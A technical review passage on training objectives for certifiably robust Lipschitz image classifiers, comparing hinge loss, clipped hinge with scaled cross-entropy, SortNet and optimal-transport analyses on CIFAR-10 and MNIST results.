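The first term is a constant, so its gradient is zero. The radius ε entered the loss only through θ, and it has dropped out too. Gradient descent therefore raises the average margin in nearly the same way whatever radius the network is meant to certify. Other researchers have analysed this objective through optimal transport, but the average margin is a poor proxy for certified accuracy, which depends on how many margins exceed 2ε.

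An example with five samples shows the difference. With ε = 0.1, a certificate needs a margin above 0.2. The table compares a starting point with two possible changes and gives the total hinge loss for each at θ = 0.2 and at a threshold above every margin.

| | Margins | Average margin | Certified | Loss at θ = 0.2 | Loss at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.40, −0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 | −0.01 | 1 | 1.15 | 2.55 |
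| Change A | −0.10, −0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| Change B | −0.40, −0.10, 0.05, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.02 | 2 | 1.05 | 2.40 |

Change A raises the margin of the worst sample, which stays misclassified, but lowers the margin of the only certified sample from 0.30 to 0.20, so no sample remains certified. Change B raises the margin of a sample just short of a certificate, which brings the number of certified samples to two. At θ = 0.5, both changes lower the hinge loss by 0.15, because only the sum of the margins affects it. At θ = 0.2, A lowers the loss more than B does, from 1.15 to 0.90, because the certified sample's drop to 0.20 adds nothing to the loss.

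These trade-offs arise when raising the margins of some samples lowers those of others, as it must for close neighbours with different labels. Hinge loss then favours the sample whose margin is easiest to raise, even if that sample has no prospect of being certified.

### Why early margins are cheap

The other half of the diagnosis is the relaxation. Zhang, Cai and colleagues had noted that networks of ℓp-distance neurons are not 1-Lipschitz when p is finite. The follow-up paper showed how large the Lipschitz constant becomes and how this affects hinge loss.

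If each of a neuron's d inputs changes by at most ε, the ℓp length of that change can reach d^(1/p)·ε, and the neuron's output can change by the same amount. The layer's Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ is therefore at most d^(1/p), which tends to 1 as p grows but is well above 1 at p = 8. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, giving a factor of 3,072^(1/8), or about 2.73. Each of the five later layers has 5,120 inputs, giving a factor of about 2.91. The product of all six factors is 568.

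The table shows the results of the same calculation at other values of p. The epochs follow from the original 800-epoch schedule, and the last two columns show each margin divided by twice the Lipschitz bound.

| p | Epoch | Lipschitz bound | Radius guaranteed by a margin of 16/255 | Radius guaranteed by a margin of 80/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 to 100 | 568 | 0.01/255 | 0.07/255 |
| 16 | about 193 | 23.8 | 0.3/255 | 1.7/255 |
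| 32 | about 287 | 4.9 | 1.6/255 | 8.2/255 |
| 64 | about 380 | 2.2 | 3.6/255 | 18/255 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 1.05 | 7.6/255 | 38/255 |
| ∞ | 751 to 800 | 1 | 8/255 | 40/255 |

At p = 8, the network can turn a tiny difference between two images into a large difference in scores. If two images of different classes are 0.3 apart, their margins can add up to at most 0.6 in a 1-Lipschitz network, but the bound at p = 8 allows a sum of 341. A margin of 80/255, or 0.31, is then easy to reach but guarantees almost no robustness, since the image can still lie very close to the decision boundary.

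As p rises, the network loses this amplification and the margins shrink. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of training samples above θ in their long run dropped sharply as soon as p began to rise and did not increase again during the relaxation. They argue that by then the network is stuck, because at high p most gradients are too close to zero to move the weights to a better solution.

Li, Xin and Zhang reached the same view of late training with a more general argument. They state that if a sequence of functions converges uniformly to the ℓ∞ norm, its gradients converge to the norm's sparse gradients, so any close approximation eventually brings back the original problem. The claim is too broad as written, because functions can converge uniformly without their gradients converging. It does hold for convex functions such as the ℓp norms, at every point where the ℓ∞ norm has a gradient.

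An upper bound of 568 could be far above the real sensitivity, so Zhang and colleagues measured it. They took a hinge-trained network, set p back to 8 without changing the weights, and searched around each test image for the change of at most 1/255 that moved a class score furthest. The score moved by 123.5 times the size of the change on average, and by 168.4 times at most. Because the search is approximate, the true sensitivity may be higher.

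The average is about a fifth of the theoretical bound but more than 100 times the value assumed in the certificate. At that sensitivity, changing every pixel value by a third of 1/255 could eliminate a margin of 80/255. However, the researchers tested only the network's final weights, and the argument concerns its weights early in training.

### Why the threshold had to be five times the required margin

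For a 1-Lipschitz network and a radius of 8/255, a θ slightly above 16/255 would be enough. But in the first 100 epochs, the network can give a sample a margin of 16/255 with hardly any real separation between the classes. Hinge loss then drops to zero for that sample, so the sample stops influencing training while gradients are plentiful. By the time p is high enough for the margin to reflect real separation, the sample's margin has fallen below θ again and the gradients are sparse.

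With a larger θ, hinge loss keeps pushing margins up for longer. According to the bounds in the table, a margin of 80/255 already guarantees a radius of 8/255 when p reaches 32, while a margin of 16/255 does so only at the very end, so a low threshold stops the push too early. But with a threshold as high as 80/255, almost no sample reaches the required margin once the amplification is gone. The loss then depends only on the average margin, not on whether each sample is certified at the target radius.

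The experiments fit this account. When Zhang and colleagues lowered θ, certified accuracy on the test set fell, and at 48/255 and below it got worse on the training set too. A tighter threshold that merely overfitted would have improved the training result. They also searched for the best threshold in other settings:

| Dataset | ε | Margin needed for a certificate | Best θ under hinge loss | Ratio |
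|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 32/255 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 80/255 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 128/255 | 4 |

The best threshold was well above the required margin in every case. The ratio between the two shrank as the radius grew, perhaps because a larger margin is harder to reach by amplification alone.

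Early saturation is unlikely to be the whole problem, because plain cross-entropy, which has no threshold, certified 33.23% at 8/255, almost the same as hinge loss. Cross-entropy does not saturate early, but it also does not take ε into account, so it too fails to focus training on the samples that could be certified.

### Samples below the threshold and misclassified samples

A sample with a margin below θ can still be classified correctly, since only a negative margin means misclassification. The argument about averages requires only that margins fall below θ, so it doesn't establish what proportion of samples is misclassified.

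The share of test samples that reach the required margin follows from the clean and certified accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report for hinge-trained networks on CIFAR-10. They trained a separate network for each radius, using the best threshold for that radius.

| ε | Misclassified | Correct but uncertified | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 39.7% | 9.4% | 50.9% |
| 8/255 | 43.2% | 23.5% | 33.3% |
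| 16/255 | 45.0% | 35.8% | 19.3% |

From the smallest radius to the largest, the share of misclassified images grows by only about five points, while the share of correctly classified but uncertified images almost quadruples. Most of the lost certified accuracy therefore comes from images that the network classifies correctly but with too small a margin. Negative margins are common at every radius, so their number alone cannot explain why hinge loss does worst at large radii.

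Few of these images are robust but not certified by the Lipschitz bound. At 16/255, a 20-step attack changed the prediction for 29.0% of all test images that the network had classified correctly. Only 6.7% withstood the attack but had no certificate. The corresponding figures at 8/255 are 19.3% and 4.2%.

Whether a radius is large depends on the data. On MNIST, the same kind of network trained on hinge loss certified 92.64% of digits at a radius of 0.3, almost ten times 8/255. It misclassified 1.5% and left 5.9% correct but uncertified. According to Li, Xin and Zhang, the closest MNIST digits of different classes are 188/255 apart, so MNIST leaves far more room for margins than CIFAR-10 does.

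Hinge loss acts on training samples, for which there is much less evidence. Zhang, Cai and colleagues report a training accuracy of 65.51% for the six-layer CIFAR-10 network with θ = 80/255, so about 34.5% of training samples had negative margins. Making the network deeper reduced this only slightly, to 31.2% at ten layers. Neither paper gives this percentage for hinge loss at 2/255 or 16/255. The test results suggest that the percentage would rise a little with the radius, but nobody appears to have measured it directly.

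If the separate runs at 8/255 are comparable, roughly a third of training samples finished with negative margins, 1.6% finished above θ, and about 64% finished in between. This middle group includes samples that need a little more margin to be certified and samples that are already certified because their margin exceeds 16/255.

### Weight averaging and ensembles

Li, Xin and Zhang tried to improve ℓ∞-distance nets without changing the loss. They blamed the sparse gradients, so they used an exponential moving average to make better use of the early epochs, when gradients are still dense. After every training step, the method moves a second copy of the weights slightly toward the current weights. This averaged copy makes the predictions.

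The effect was tiny. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network with a conventional top section went from 35.17% certified accuracy to 35.42%. The 35.17% baseline was a rerun, and the original paper had already reported 35.42% without averaging. Certified accuracy rose by 0.22 percentage points on MNIST and fell by the same amount on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

They also combined several networks. A weighted average of 1-Lipschitz functions is also 1-Lipschitz, so an ensemble of pure distance nets keeps the simple margin certificate. A perturbation must also fool many differently trained networks at once. Ten copies of a small convolutional network with a conventional top section certified 33.42% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 29.54% for one copy. The ensemble still certified fewer images than the single large network, and on MNIST an ensemble of five large networks did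 slightly worse than one.

The CIFAR-10 ensemble's reported accuracy under attack is 31.38%, two points below its certified accuracy. This is impossible if both figures cover the same images and radius, so at least one must be wrong or come from a different evaluation.

The theory predicts that certified training error falls as an ensemble grows, because averaging brings each sample's margin closer to its expected value. The proof assumes that every network in the ensemble classifies every training sample correctly. If a sample's expected margin is negative, averaging more networks makes the wrong answer more consistent.

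## The 2021 repair: scaled cross-entropy with a clipped hinge loss

Hinge loss with a low θ stops widening margins too early, and cross-entropy takes no account of ε, so neither works well alone. Zhang and colleagues added the two together, capped the hinge, and shifted the weight from cross-entropy to the hinge as training went on. For one sample, their objective is

λ · CE(s·g(x), y) + min(hinge(g(x)/θ, y), 1),

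where g(x) is the list of class scores, y the true class, CE the cross-entropy, s a learned scale and λ a weight that shrinks during training. The hinge in this formula asks for a margin of 1, so dividing the scores by θ turns it into a demand for a margin of θ. With the cap, the hinge term has three parts:

- at a margin of zero or below, it is 1;
- between zero and θ, it is 1 − margin/θ;
- at θ or above, it is 0.

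This is the *clipped hinge loss*, also called ramp loss. MACER and MMA training had already applied their hinge terms only to correctly classified samples. Zhang and colleagues instead wanted to work around the optimisation problems that the ℓp-relaxation causes.

### Why the scores need a scale

Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the scores, although adding the same constant to all of them leaves it unchanged. Training can adjust the scale in an ordinary network by enlarging the last layer's weights, but not in an ℓ∞-distance net, because the output of a distance neuron can't change by more than its inputs do.

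Suppose the score for a photograph's true class is 0.2 higher than each of the nine other scores, about three times the margin that a certificate at 8/255 requires. Without scaling, cross-entropy gives the true class a probability of only 12% and a loss of 2.12. A ten-way tie would give 10% and 2.30, so the loss barely distinguishes a robust prediction from a tie. Multiplying the scores by 20 raises the probability to 86% and lowers the loss to 0.15.

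Zhang and colleagues start s at 1 and adjust it by gradient descent. Raising s lowers the loss on a sample if the true class scores above the probability-weighted average of all the scores, and raises the loss if it scores below. Gradient descent therefore tends to raise s on clearly correct samples and lower it on clearly misclassified ones. A learned scale can also adapt as the margins shrink during the relaxation. Since s does not change which class scores highest, it can be discarded after training, and the certificate uses the unscaled margin.

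### Why the hinge is flat for negative margins

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the cap. First, cross-entropy already trains on misclassified samples, and does so better than the hinge loss because its gradient reaches every score, not just two. Second, late in training, when p is large and gradients are sparse, a sample that is still misclassified has little chance of becoming robust, so training on it is mostly wasted. Third, the capped loss is closer in shape to the quantity of interest, which counts each sample as either certified or not.

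In the five-sample example, change A lowered ordinary hinge loss by raising a misclassified sample's margin at the expense of the only certified sample. With clipping at θ = 0.2, change A instead raises the loss from 3.25 to 3.5, because the gain on the misclassified sample no longer reduces it. Change B, which made a second sample certified, lowers the loss from 3.25 to 2.75. B still ranks ahead of A even at θ = 0.5, which is above every margin in the example. There, A raises the clipped loss from 4.1 to 4.4, and B lowers it from 4.1 to 3.8.

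Even with the cap, the loss for correctly classified samples below θ depends only on the sum of their margins. If θ is 0.5 and two samples have margins of 0.25, raising one to 0.35 and lowering the other to 0.15 leaves the loss unchanged, but the second sample loses its certificate at ε = 0.1. The settings that worked best at ε = 8/255 used θ = 48/255, so a sample that just reaches the required margin of 16/255 still has two thirds of the maximum hinge term.

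### How the weight moves during training

At a fixed λ, the clipped hinge and cross-entropy act on different samples. The table shows how fast each term falls as the margin grows, using θ = 48/255 (0.188), the two-class form of cross-entropy and an example value of s = 20. The two λ values are the start and end of the schedule that gave the best result.

| Margin | Clipped hinge | Hinge pull | Cross-entropy pull, λ = 0.1 | Cross-entropy pull, λ = 0.0005 |
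|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.010 |
| −0.08 | 1 | 0 | 1.66 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 5.3 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 0.08 | 0.58 | 5.3 | 0.34 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |

Training has three phases, which follow the ℓp-relaxation. While p stays at 8, amplification can easily put margins far outside the narrow band from zero to θ. The clipped hinge is flat on both sides of that band, so cross-entropy supplies the gradient there. If a sample gets past θ only through amplification, cross-entropy still pushes its margin wider while gradients are plentiful, which a low-threshold hinge loss failed to do.

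As p then rises to 1,000, λ falls exponentially. If λ goes from 0.1 to 0.0005, it is about 0.022 at p = 32 and 0.006 at p = 100, falling by slightly more than half each time p doubles. The amplification disappears over the same period, so the hinge becomes a meaningful test of robustness as it comes to dominate the objective.

In the last phase, which uses the exact maximum, cross-entropy has almost no weight. In the table's example, a sample with a margin of 0.05 has more than 500 times the influence of one at −0.40, so the samples the model still gets wrong have little effect on training.

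### Results by radius

Zhang and colleagues kept the architecture of the hinge-trained network and ran each setting eight times. The table compares the median results on CIFAR-10 with those of the hinge-trained networks, all in per cent. The final column is the share of correctly classified images that also have a certificate.

| ε | Clean, hinge | Clean, mixture | Certified, hinge | Certified, mixture | Gain in points | Correct images certified |
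|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.33 | 60.61 | 50.94 | 54.12 | 3.18 | 84 → 89 |
| 8/255 | 56.80 | 54.30 | 33.30 | 40.06 | 6.76 | 59 → 74 |
| 16/255 | 55.05 | 48.50 | 19.28 | 29.04 | 9.76 | 35 → 60 |

The gain in certified accuracy grows with the radius, as the diagnosis predicts. At 16/255, the largest radius, certified accuracy was about 1.5 times its level under hinge loss. The improvement came from images that the network classified correctly but without a certificate, whose share of the test set fell from 35.8% to 19.5%. Misclassification rose from 45.0% to 51.5%, which lowered clean accuracy by 6.55 points.

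On MNIST, where digits of different classes lie much further apart, there was less room for improvement. Certified accuracy rose from 97.70% to 97.95% at a radius of 0.1 and from 92.64% to 93.20% at 0.3, with no loss of clean accuracy.

The new network's certified accuracy is higher mainly because its predictions are harder to change, though the bound also became somewhat tighter. A certificate is only a lower bound on robustness, so certified accuracy can rise through a tighter bound even if the predictions are just as fragile. But accuracy under attack also rose. With a 100-step attack at 8/255, the hinge-trained network classified 36.19% of test images correctly, and the new one classified 41.84% correctly.

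At 16/255, the best interval-trained network certified 24.48% with a clean accuracy of 36.65%. The hinge-trained distance net had been well behind it, but the repaired one beat it on both measures. At 2/255, the repaired net still trailed COLT, which combines adversarial training with exact verification and certified 60.5%. However, COLT needed about 100,000 seconds to certify its test images, while the distance net needed less than two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a Lipschitz limit offers little advantage at very small radii, where distance nets are harder to optimise and generalise less well than conventional networks.

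### Which parts of the objective matter

The ablation at 8/255 compares objectives with separately tuned settings. Figures are medians of five runs, in per cent.

| Objective | θ | λ | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 80/255 | none | 56.80 | 33.30 |
| Cross-entropy, s = 1 | none | none | 55.58 | 33.23 |
| Cross-entropy with offset θ | 32/255 | none | 53.37 | 34.91 |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, fixed λ | 48/255 | 0.02 | 53.51 | 39.24 |
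| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, decaying λ | 48/255 | 0.1 → 0 | 54.30 | 40.06 |
| Clipped hinge alone | not stated | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Without amplification (s = 1), cross-entropy's gradient hardly varies over margins of a few tenths, so cross-entropy, like hinge loss, comes close to rewarding the average margin. This helps explain why the two losses nearly tie.

Subtracting θ from the true class's score before computing cross-entropy puts ε back into the objective. The resulting loss has the same form as the smoothed hinge in Lipschitz-margin training, plus a learned scale. This change adds only about 1.6 points. Most of the improvement appears when cross-entropy and the clipped hinge are combined, even with a fixed λ.

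With clipped hinge loss alone, the trained network is no more accurate than guessing among ten classes. An untrained network misclassifies about nine in ten images, and none of those images contributes a gradient. The network can also get stuck in a degenerate solution. If it labels every image "cat" with a margin above θ, the cats have zero loss, all other images have a loss of 1, where the function is flat, and every gradient is zero. Such a network would have clean and certified accuracies of 10%, the same as in the table.

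When λ is fixed, its value matters a great deal. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of certified accuracy over five runs, and the last column is the share of correctly classified images that also have a certificate.

| Fixed λ | Certified | Spread | Clean | Correct images certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.67 | 0.25 | 58.99 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 38.82 | 0.14 | 56.50 | 69 |
| 0.02 | 39.24 | 0.37 | 53.51 | 73 |
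| 0.01 | 38.05 | 1.31 | 50.48 | 75 |
| 0.005 | 37.03 | 2.64 | 47.51 | 78 |

Lowering λ to about 0.02 raises certified accuracy and reduces clean accuracy. Below that, both fall and results vary more between runs, as expected near the collapse at zero. The upper rows also show that the loss of clean accuracy at 8/255 depends partly on the choice of settings. At λ = 0.1, the mixture beats hinge loss by 2.2 points in clean accuracy and 4.4 in certified accuracy. The headline result has lower clean accuracy because Zhang and colleagues chose their settings for certified accuracy.

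Letting λ decay adds 0.8 points over the best fixed value, roughly twice the spread between runs. More usefully, it makes tuning easier. When Zhang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of starting values from 0.02 to 0.2 and final values from 0.0001 to 0.002, certified accuracy stayed between 39.12% and 40.06%.

The ablation has no row for cross-entropy plus an *unclipped* hinge, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the cap from the benefit of having two terms. The case for the cap rests on the argument about misclassified samples, which is persuasive but isn't a measurement. The scale s was tuned by hand for plain cross-entropy but learned in every other row that used it. The hinge row matches the original paper's figures to the second decimal, so it probably wasn't rerun under the new training settings.

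Longer training accounts for little of the gain. The network that reached 40.06% certified accuracy trained for 1,300 epochs, while the hinge-trained network trained for 800. With only 800 epochs, a network trained on the new objective still reached 39.61% certified accuracy, with a clean accuracy of 54.52%.

### The threshold is still higher than the certificate needs

The new objective lowered the best θ from 10ε to 6ε, still three times the 2ε that a certificate requires. The table shows certified test accuracy at 8/255 for each θ, and the gain over the 33.30% achieved with hinge loss.

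| θ as a multiple of ε | θ | Certified, % | Points above hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3ε | 24/255 | 35.23 | 1.9 |
| 4ε | 32/255 | 38.47 | 5.2 |
| 5ε | 40/255 | 39.55 | 6.3 |
| 6ε | 48/255 | 40.06 | 6.8 |
| 7ε | 56/255 | 39.46 | 6.2 |
| 8ε | 64/255 | 39.05 | 5.8 |
| 9ε | 72/255 | 38.68 | 5.4 |
| 10ε | 80/255 | 38.31 | 5.0 |

The entry at 10ε is the most informative because it uses the old hinge threshold. At that threshold, the new objective still certifies five points more than hinge loss did, so a better choice of θ explains less than two of the 6.76 points gained.

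On the *training* images, the best threshold moved close to 2ε, the value the certificate requires. Under the old hinge loss, it had been 6ε, and the best certified training accuracy was about ten points lower. The new loss therefore largely fixed the original problem, that a low threshold hurt accuracy even on the training images. A gap between training and test images remains. Margins tend to be smaller on new images, and training for three times the necessary margin leaves some to spare. This suggests that overfitting is the next obstacle, and later work on generated training data supports that reading.

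### SortNet

The same objective, with a cosmetic change, trained the next network to hold the best result. In the 2022 paper that analysed logical functions, Zhang and colleagues also introduced SortNet, which generalises the distance neuron. Instead of returning only the largest gap between inputs and weights, a SortNet neuron sorts the gaps from largest to smallest and returns a weighted sum, with weights

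(1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², and so on.

These weights add up to at most 1, so the neuron is still 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. At ρ = 0 it returns only the largest gap and so reduces to a distance neuron. At ρ = 0.3, gaps of 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.21 × 0.1 = 0.301.

Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would be slow, so during training SortNet drops each input at random with probability ρ and takes the largest gap among those that remain. In the example, the larger gap remains 70% of the time, and the output is 0.4. Only the smaller gap remains 21% of the time, giving 0.1, and neither remains the other 9% of the time, giving zero. The average is again 0.301. The random dropping also acts as dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting.

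For misclassified samples, the SortNet objective sets the hinge term to 0 instead of 1. The loss therefore jumps when a sample crosses the decision boundary, as in MACER, but the gradients on either side match those of the clipped hinge. Zhang and colleagues set the starting value of λ in proportion to 1/ε because the hinge's gradient has magnitude 1/θ and θ grows roughly with ε. On CIFAR-10, they used θ = 16/255 for a radius of 2/255 and θ = 48/255 for a radius of 8/255, and λ fell to a hundredth of its starting value during the relaxation.

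SortNet's headline figure of 40.39% at 8/255 is the best of eight runs. The median is 40.08%, almost the same as the repaired distance net's median of 40.06%. The new architecture helped more at 2/255, where its median was 56.22% and even its worst run, at 55.97%, beat the distance net's 54.12%. Clean accuracy there was also about five points higher. The objective had helped most at the larger radius, where SortNet's richer neuron added almost nothing.

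The 2021 recipe did not carry over to TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Zhang and colleagues searched over θ and both ends of the λ schedule, but their best distance net certified only 11.04% of test images at a radius of 1/255, compared with 16.31% for the earlier distance net with a conventional top section. They suspect that the recipe doesn't suit large numbers of classes. The net's clean accuracy was only 12.57%. If its training accuracy was similarly low, the clipped hinge had very few samples to work on.

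SortNet with a conventional top section reached 18.18% on the same dataset, again the best of several runs. The top section isn't 1-Lipschitz, so the simple margin certificate doesn't apply. The objective instead applies the hinge to the worst-case margin from interval bound propagation, and training raises ε gradually, as in other interval methods.

### The best result at 8/255

The highest published deterministic certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 appears to be 41.78%. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues reached it in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024) by training SortNet on extra images. A diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set generated ten million images, and 70% of the training images in each epoch came from this pool. Clean accuracy was 54.75%.

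They got this result after removing SortNet's dropout. By the neuron's definition, removing it sets ρ to 0 and leaves only the largest gap. If their code follows this definition, the network that set the record is effectively an ℓ∞-distance net, trained with cross-entropy and a hinge loss applied only to correctly classified samples.

| SortNet training | Certified, original images only | Certified, with generated images |
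|---|---|---|
| With dropout, 3,000 epochs | 39.72 | 41.32 |
| Without dropout, 3,000 epochs | 37.44 | 41.71 |
| Without dropout, 6,000 epochs | 36.50 | 41.78 |

On the original images, removing dropout lowered accuracy by more than two points and longer training also hurt, but both changes helped slightly when generated images were added. Altstidl and colleagues also found that certified accuracy improved more when the extra data did more to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. This is consistent with the threshold results, where the networks were overfitting once the loss no longer degenerated into an average.

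More generated data is unlikely to raise the figure much further. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, lists 41.76% with one million generated images, practically the same as with ten million. On CIFAR-100, the extra images nearly doubled SortNet's certified accuracy at the same radius, but only from 9.20% to 17.28%.

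Altstidl and colleagues trained the ℓ∞-distance net for 800 epochs without extra data and got 34.25% certified accuracy and 57.34% clean accuracy, whereas the repaired network had reached 39.61% and 54.52% in the same number of epochs. The new figures are much closer to those of the old hinge-trained network, so the rerun may have used the older objective. They did reproduce the result for SortNet, whose objective is nearly the same as the repaired one, with 39.72% falling within the range of its original eight runs.

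ReLU networks lead at smaller ℓ∞ radii, but not on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. De Palma left that setting out of a 2026 comparison of certified training for ReLU networks because Lipschitz-based methods have been the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. The 2021 change of objective added 6.76 points in this setting. Since then, the richer neuron and ten million extra images have together added 1.72 points.

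## What theory says about averaged and clipped margins, 2020 to 2026

The 2021 repair relied on two assumptions, that average margin is a poor training goal and that a loss with no gradient on misclassified samples is a better one. Theorists had already begun to study both. Optimal transport describes exactly what a network learns when it maximises average margin. Researchers who study surrogate losses, which stand in for an error count during training, ask whether a classifier trained perfectly, to the lowest possible hinge loss, would also be the most robust.

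### Average margin as a transport problem

When a 1-Lipschitz network classifies samples from two equally large classes by the sign of a single score f, the margin is y·f, where the label y is +1 or −1. For a correct prediction, the margin is the certified radius. If each sample of one class is paired with a different sample of the other, the scores in a pair can differ by at most the distance between the two samples, so their margins add up to at most that distance. Every pairing therefore gives an upper bound on the average margin, and the pairing with the shortest total distance gives the tightest of these bounds.

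Some 1-Lipschitz function reaches this upper bound, by a classical theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. The highest possible average margin is therefore half the average distance in the shortest pairing. That average distance is the *Wasserstein-1 distance* between the classes, the least average distance that the samples of one class would have to move to coincide with the other class.

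Suppose five samples of class A lie on a line at 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, five samples of class B lie at 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, and the score can change by at most one per unit of distance. The pairing with the shortest total distance joins each A to the B three units to its right, so the highest average margin is 1.5. To reach it, the score must rise by three from each A to its partner. The score can fall by at most one between that B and the next A, so it rises by at least two from each pair to the next. The third A therefore scores higher than the first B, and no threshold separates the classes.

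| Position | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 19 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | |
| Margin, highest average | 4.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Margin, boundaries midway between neighbours | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The first function misclassifies three of the ten samples, and no function with an average margin of 1.5 does better. The second has less than half the average margin but classifies every sample correctly, with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

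Béthune and colleagues use this layout to prove that the accuracy of an average-margin classifier can be arbitrarily close to one half, even when the classes don't overlap. They put the limit for 20 samples per class at 52.5%. Their figure is slightly too low, since the sawtooth function in the table reaches 55% when extended to 40 samples, but the limit still approaches one half as samples are added.

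They also show that the average-margin classifier is the most robust one when robustness is measured by the average certified radius, with the radii of wrong predictions counted as negative. The signed distance function, such as the second function in the table, is at the other extreme, and its score gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. If the boundary belongs to the most accurate classifier possible, no equally accurate classifier has larger certificates.

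### Combining average margin with hinge loss

*Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2020) found the same weakness on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interleaved crescents. The crescents are easy to separate, but the average-margin network's scores for them overlapped. The paper also notes that hinge loss turns into the average-margin objective if its threshold exceeds every sample's margin. Zhang and colleagues later measured this effect on CIFAR-10.

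Their remedy keeps the average margin and adds a hinge with a reachable threshold. For one sample, the loss is

−margin + α · max(0, θ − margin).

Below θ, each unit of margin lowers the loss by 1 + α. Above θ, each unit still lowers the loss by 1, so samples that have passed the threshold continue to influence training. In the ten-sample example with θ = 0.5, the sawtooth function has an average loss of −1.5 + 0.8α, and the midway function, which is the accurate one, has −0.7. The midway function therefore has the lower loss once α exceeds 1.

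Minimising the combined loss is still a transport problem, but a sample may now count up to 1 + α times as much as in the original pairing. The solution gives more weight to the closest pairs of opposite class, which are the hardest to classify. Serrurier and colleagues also state that, for any α ≥ 0, the minimiser makes no errors when the classes are more than twice the threshold distance apart. This cannot hold as written, because the weight on the hinge has to be large enough. At α = 0 the loss is just the average margin, and the ten-sample example has three errors.

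The task in the largest experiment was to detect eyeglasses in face photographs from the CelebA dataset. All the networks in the table except the adversarially trained one had gradient-preserving layers. The combined loss used α = 50 and θ = 1. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly when clean and under two ℓ2 attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini–Wagner (CW).

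| Training | Clean | PGD, radius 2 | PGD, radius 5 | CW, radius 2 | CW, radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 98.0 | 82.0 | 61.4 | 32.1 | 13.2 |
| Hinge | 97.2 | 88.7 | 34.9 | 80.8 | 29.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 94.5 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Combined | 96.1 | 88.8 | 69.8 | 88.6 | 56.4 |

At radius 5, the combined loss is roughly twice as accurate as hinge loss under attack, but its clean accuracy is about one point lower. The likely reason for the improvement is that a hinge with θ = 1 stops widening margins at a certified radius of 1, far below the tested radius. A hinge with a higher threshold might have reduced the difference, but the comparison doesn't include one. The accuracies under attack were also measured against known attacks and aren't certified, and the correction factor that Serrurier and colleagues used for convolutions is an estimate, not a strict bound on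 the Lipschitz constant.

### Choosing a point between accuracy and radius

Hinge loss, the combined loss and cross-entropy each have a setting that shifts a network between high accuracy and large certified radii. For hinge it is θ, for the combined loss mainly α, and for cross-entropy the constant that multiplies the scores. When that constant, s, is small, two-class cross-entropy is approximately

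log 2 − s · margin/2,

so minimising it again maximises the average margin.

Béthune and colleagues measured the effect by training a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at six values of s. The table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

| s | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 |
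| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 |

The best value of s, a constant in the loss, falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5 as the radius grows. Larger radii therefore need a loss closer to the average margin, but lowering s further to 0.25 gives lower certified accuracy at every radius than s = 0.5. At a radius of 108/255, the same architecture certifies 2% or 30% of the test images depending on s.

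The loss also affects certification when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. Béthune and colleagues gave the CIFAR-100 images random labels and trained a simple 1-Lipschitz network to memorise them. With cross-entropy at s = 256, the network learned 99.9% of the labels and certified 38% of the training images at 36/255. With the combined loss at α = 256 and θ = 36/255, it learned 99.8% and certified 91% at the same radius, but 19% at 72/255, twice the threshold. Accuracy on new images was 1%, as expected with 100 classes and random labels, so the result concerns only what the network can fit.

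The final value of s seems to matter more than the path training takes to reach it. On Fashion-MNIST, Béthune and colleagues trained one network with s rising from 1 to 2 and another with s falling from 4 to 2. The two networks reached validation accuracies of 77.5% and 77.2%, and their predictions agreed on 93.5% of the images. In ℓ∞-distance nets, by contrast, the early epochs at low p largely determine the final result.

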